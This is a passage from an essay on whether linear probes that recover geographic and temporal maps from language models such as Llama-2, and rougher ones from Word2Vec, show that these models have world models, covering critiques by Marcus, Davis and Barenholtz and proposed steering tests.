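When Gurnee and Tegmark published their maps in 2023, critics replied that such maps were not new. Ruder, in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, found them unsurprising after Word2Vec's success with countries and capitals, and called for comparisons with older models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to the maps that Louwerse and Zwaan had made from newspapers in 2009, and objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". The objection can be set out as an argument:

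1. Probes find maps in language models.
2. Probes find rougher maps in Word2Vec.
3. Word2Vec has no world model.
4. Therefore, finding a map with a probe does not show that a language model has a world model.

The measurements support the first two steps well, but the claim that Word2Vec has no world model rests mostly on intuition. In a comment on jacob_drori's *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024), gwern notes that people dismiss language models because Word2Vec, which "obviously" has no world model, learns much the same things. Someone impressed by the maps could instead conclude that Word2Vec has a simple world model too, because text contains a map and both systems learn it.

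Karkada and colleagues' work gives this reply some support. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted a compact model of whatever produced the text with a huge collection of separate correlations, and Barenholtz places static embeddings in the second category. But in Karkada and colleagues' theory, a hidden variable such as the season affects how often thousands of words occur together, and compressing the counts recovers that variable. The months still formed a circle after every direct link between them was deleted, which would be surprising if the vectors recorded only separate correlations. In this modest sense, Word2Vec models part of what produced the text.

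Barenholtz searched for the words whose vectors are most similar to those of eastern or western places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "centred", and western places were closer to American universities, such as UCLA and Purdue. British spelling is related to longitude only through the history of who settled and ruled where. A probe can combine many such clues into a fairly good map even if the vectors contain nothing that works as a position.

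If Word2Vec has a world model, then showing that Llama-2 has one tells us little about what Llama-2 can do. Word2Vec can't plan a route, and it can't compare the latitudes of two cities unless someone adds a probe. Marcus would reject a definition that includes Word2Vec, since he expects a world model to support reliable inferences about new questions.

Defenders of world models can also accept the argument and rely on other evidence. The argument applies only to maps as rough as Word2Vec's, and Llama-2's are much more precise, with a median error less than a third of that of the entity vectors. This precision is only limited evidence for a world model, though, because richer word associations could also make a map more precise, and nobody has specified how precise a map must be to show a world model.

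Evidence that a model uses what a probe finds is stronger than the probe's success alone, but it doesn't rule out word associations either. When Poerner and colleagues replaced names in BERT's input with static entity vectors, BERT answered more of the hard-to-guess questions correctly, so it must have used information from those vectors. A similar experiment could show how much of a larger model's map consists of word associations. Researchers would build a direction for latitude or date from GloVe, convert it into the model's activation space with a linear transformation like the one Barenholtz fitted, and steer the model with it. If this changed the model's answers as much as steering with the probe's direction did, word associations would be enough to explain the part of the map that the model uses.

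Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't show that language models have world models, not that they lack them. If we decide that Word2Vec does have a world model, decoding may be enough to show one, but it doesn't show anything that distinguishes language models from Word2Vec.

### Cities in the Atlantic

Marcus also quotes objections from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that don't depend on Word2Vec. Gurnee and Tegmark's plot puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis suggests asking the model how far one of these cities is from a city that the plot places correctly. If the model used this map, its answer would be wrong in the same way, but Davis strongly doubts that it would be.

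The test is sensible, but some of the misplacement comes from the probe. Least-squares fitting pulls predictions towards the average. Suppose the average longitude of the training places is 20 degrees east. New York, at 74 degrees west, is 94 degrees from that average. With an R² of 0.91, the probe will typically put places at that longitude only 0.91 × 94 = 86 degrees from the average, at 66 degrees west. For New York, that is nearly 700 km out to sea, but this pull towards the average would not explain larger errors.

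A correct answer about distances would therefore show that the model doesn't rely on the probe's estimate, but the model might still use position in some other form. A stronger test would move a city's activation and check whether the distances the model gives change to match. None of the intervention studies described here did this.

Davis also points out that longitude in this map never wraps around, which is why Fiji and Samoa end up at opposite edges. This is true of the probe, but it follows from the labels that Gurnee and Tegmark chose. Chen and colleagues instead trained some of their probes to minimise distance on a sphere. jacob_drori replaced latitude φ and longitude λ with a position in three dimensions:

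(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

In these coordinates, Fiji and Samoa are only about 1,150 km apart, as they should be. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B predicted the positions of held-out landmarks with an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured straight through the Earth. The test left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model got their country wrong, which makes the average error look somewhat smaller.

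The activations therefore do support a map that wraps around. But jacob_drori wanted to learn whether models use a globe, for example to work out distances, and the probe shows only that one can be recovered. The post has no static baseline either, and word counts might also be enough to produce a globe. Storan and colleagues extended the co-occurrence theory and derived a sphere for the stars. Their result would also apply to places if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between them.

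### Where the information comes from, its form and its use

Much of this dispute conflates three questions: where the information comes from, how the model represents it, and whether the model uses it. The participants focus on different ones.

| | Where it comes from | Its form | Its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Text | Roughly linear coordinates | Not shown by probes |
| Marcus and Davis | What people write about places | Correlations, not a proper map | Probably little |
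| Barenholtz | Word associations could supply much of it | Decoding can't settle it | Outside the reach of static baselines |
| Karkada and colleagues | Word counts shaped by time and place | Smooth waves that form circles, curves and sheets | Models compute with it |

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a representation can come from word counts and still be useful to a model. Karkada and colleagues trace the geometry to word counts and also hold that models use it, citing work on calendar arithmetic and on how models decide where to break a line of text.

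For places, the form of the representation is the hardest thing to establish, because a list of countries and a true map lead to very similar probe scores, and editing the activations has very similar effects. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by moving the activation for Paris east in steps and asking the model for the country at each one. If the model used coordinates, it should name Germany, Czechia and Ukraine in turn. If it stored countries separately, its answers would not necessarily pass through the countries in between, although a shared feature for Central or Eastern Europe could produce part of the same sequence.
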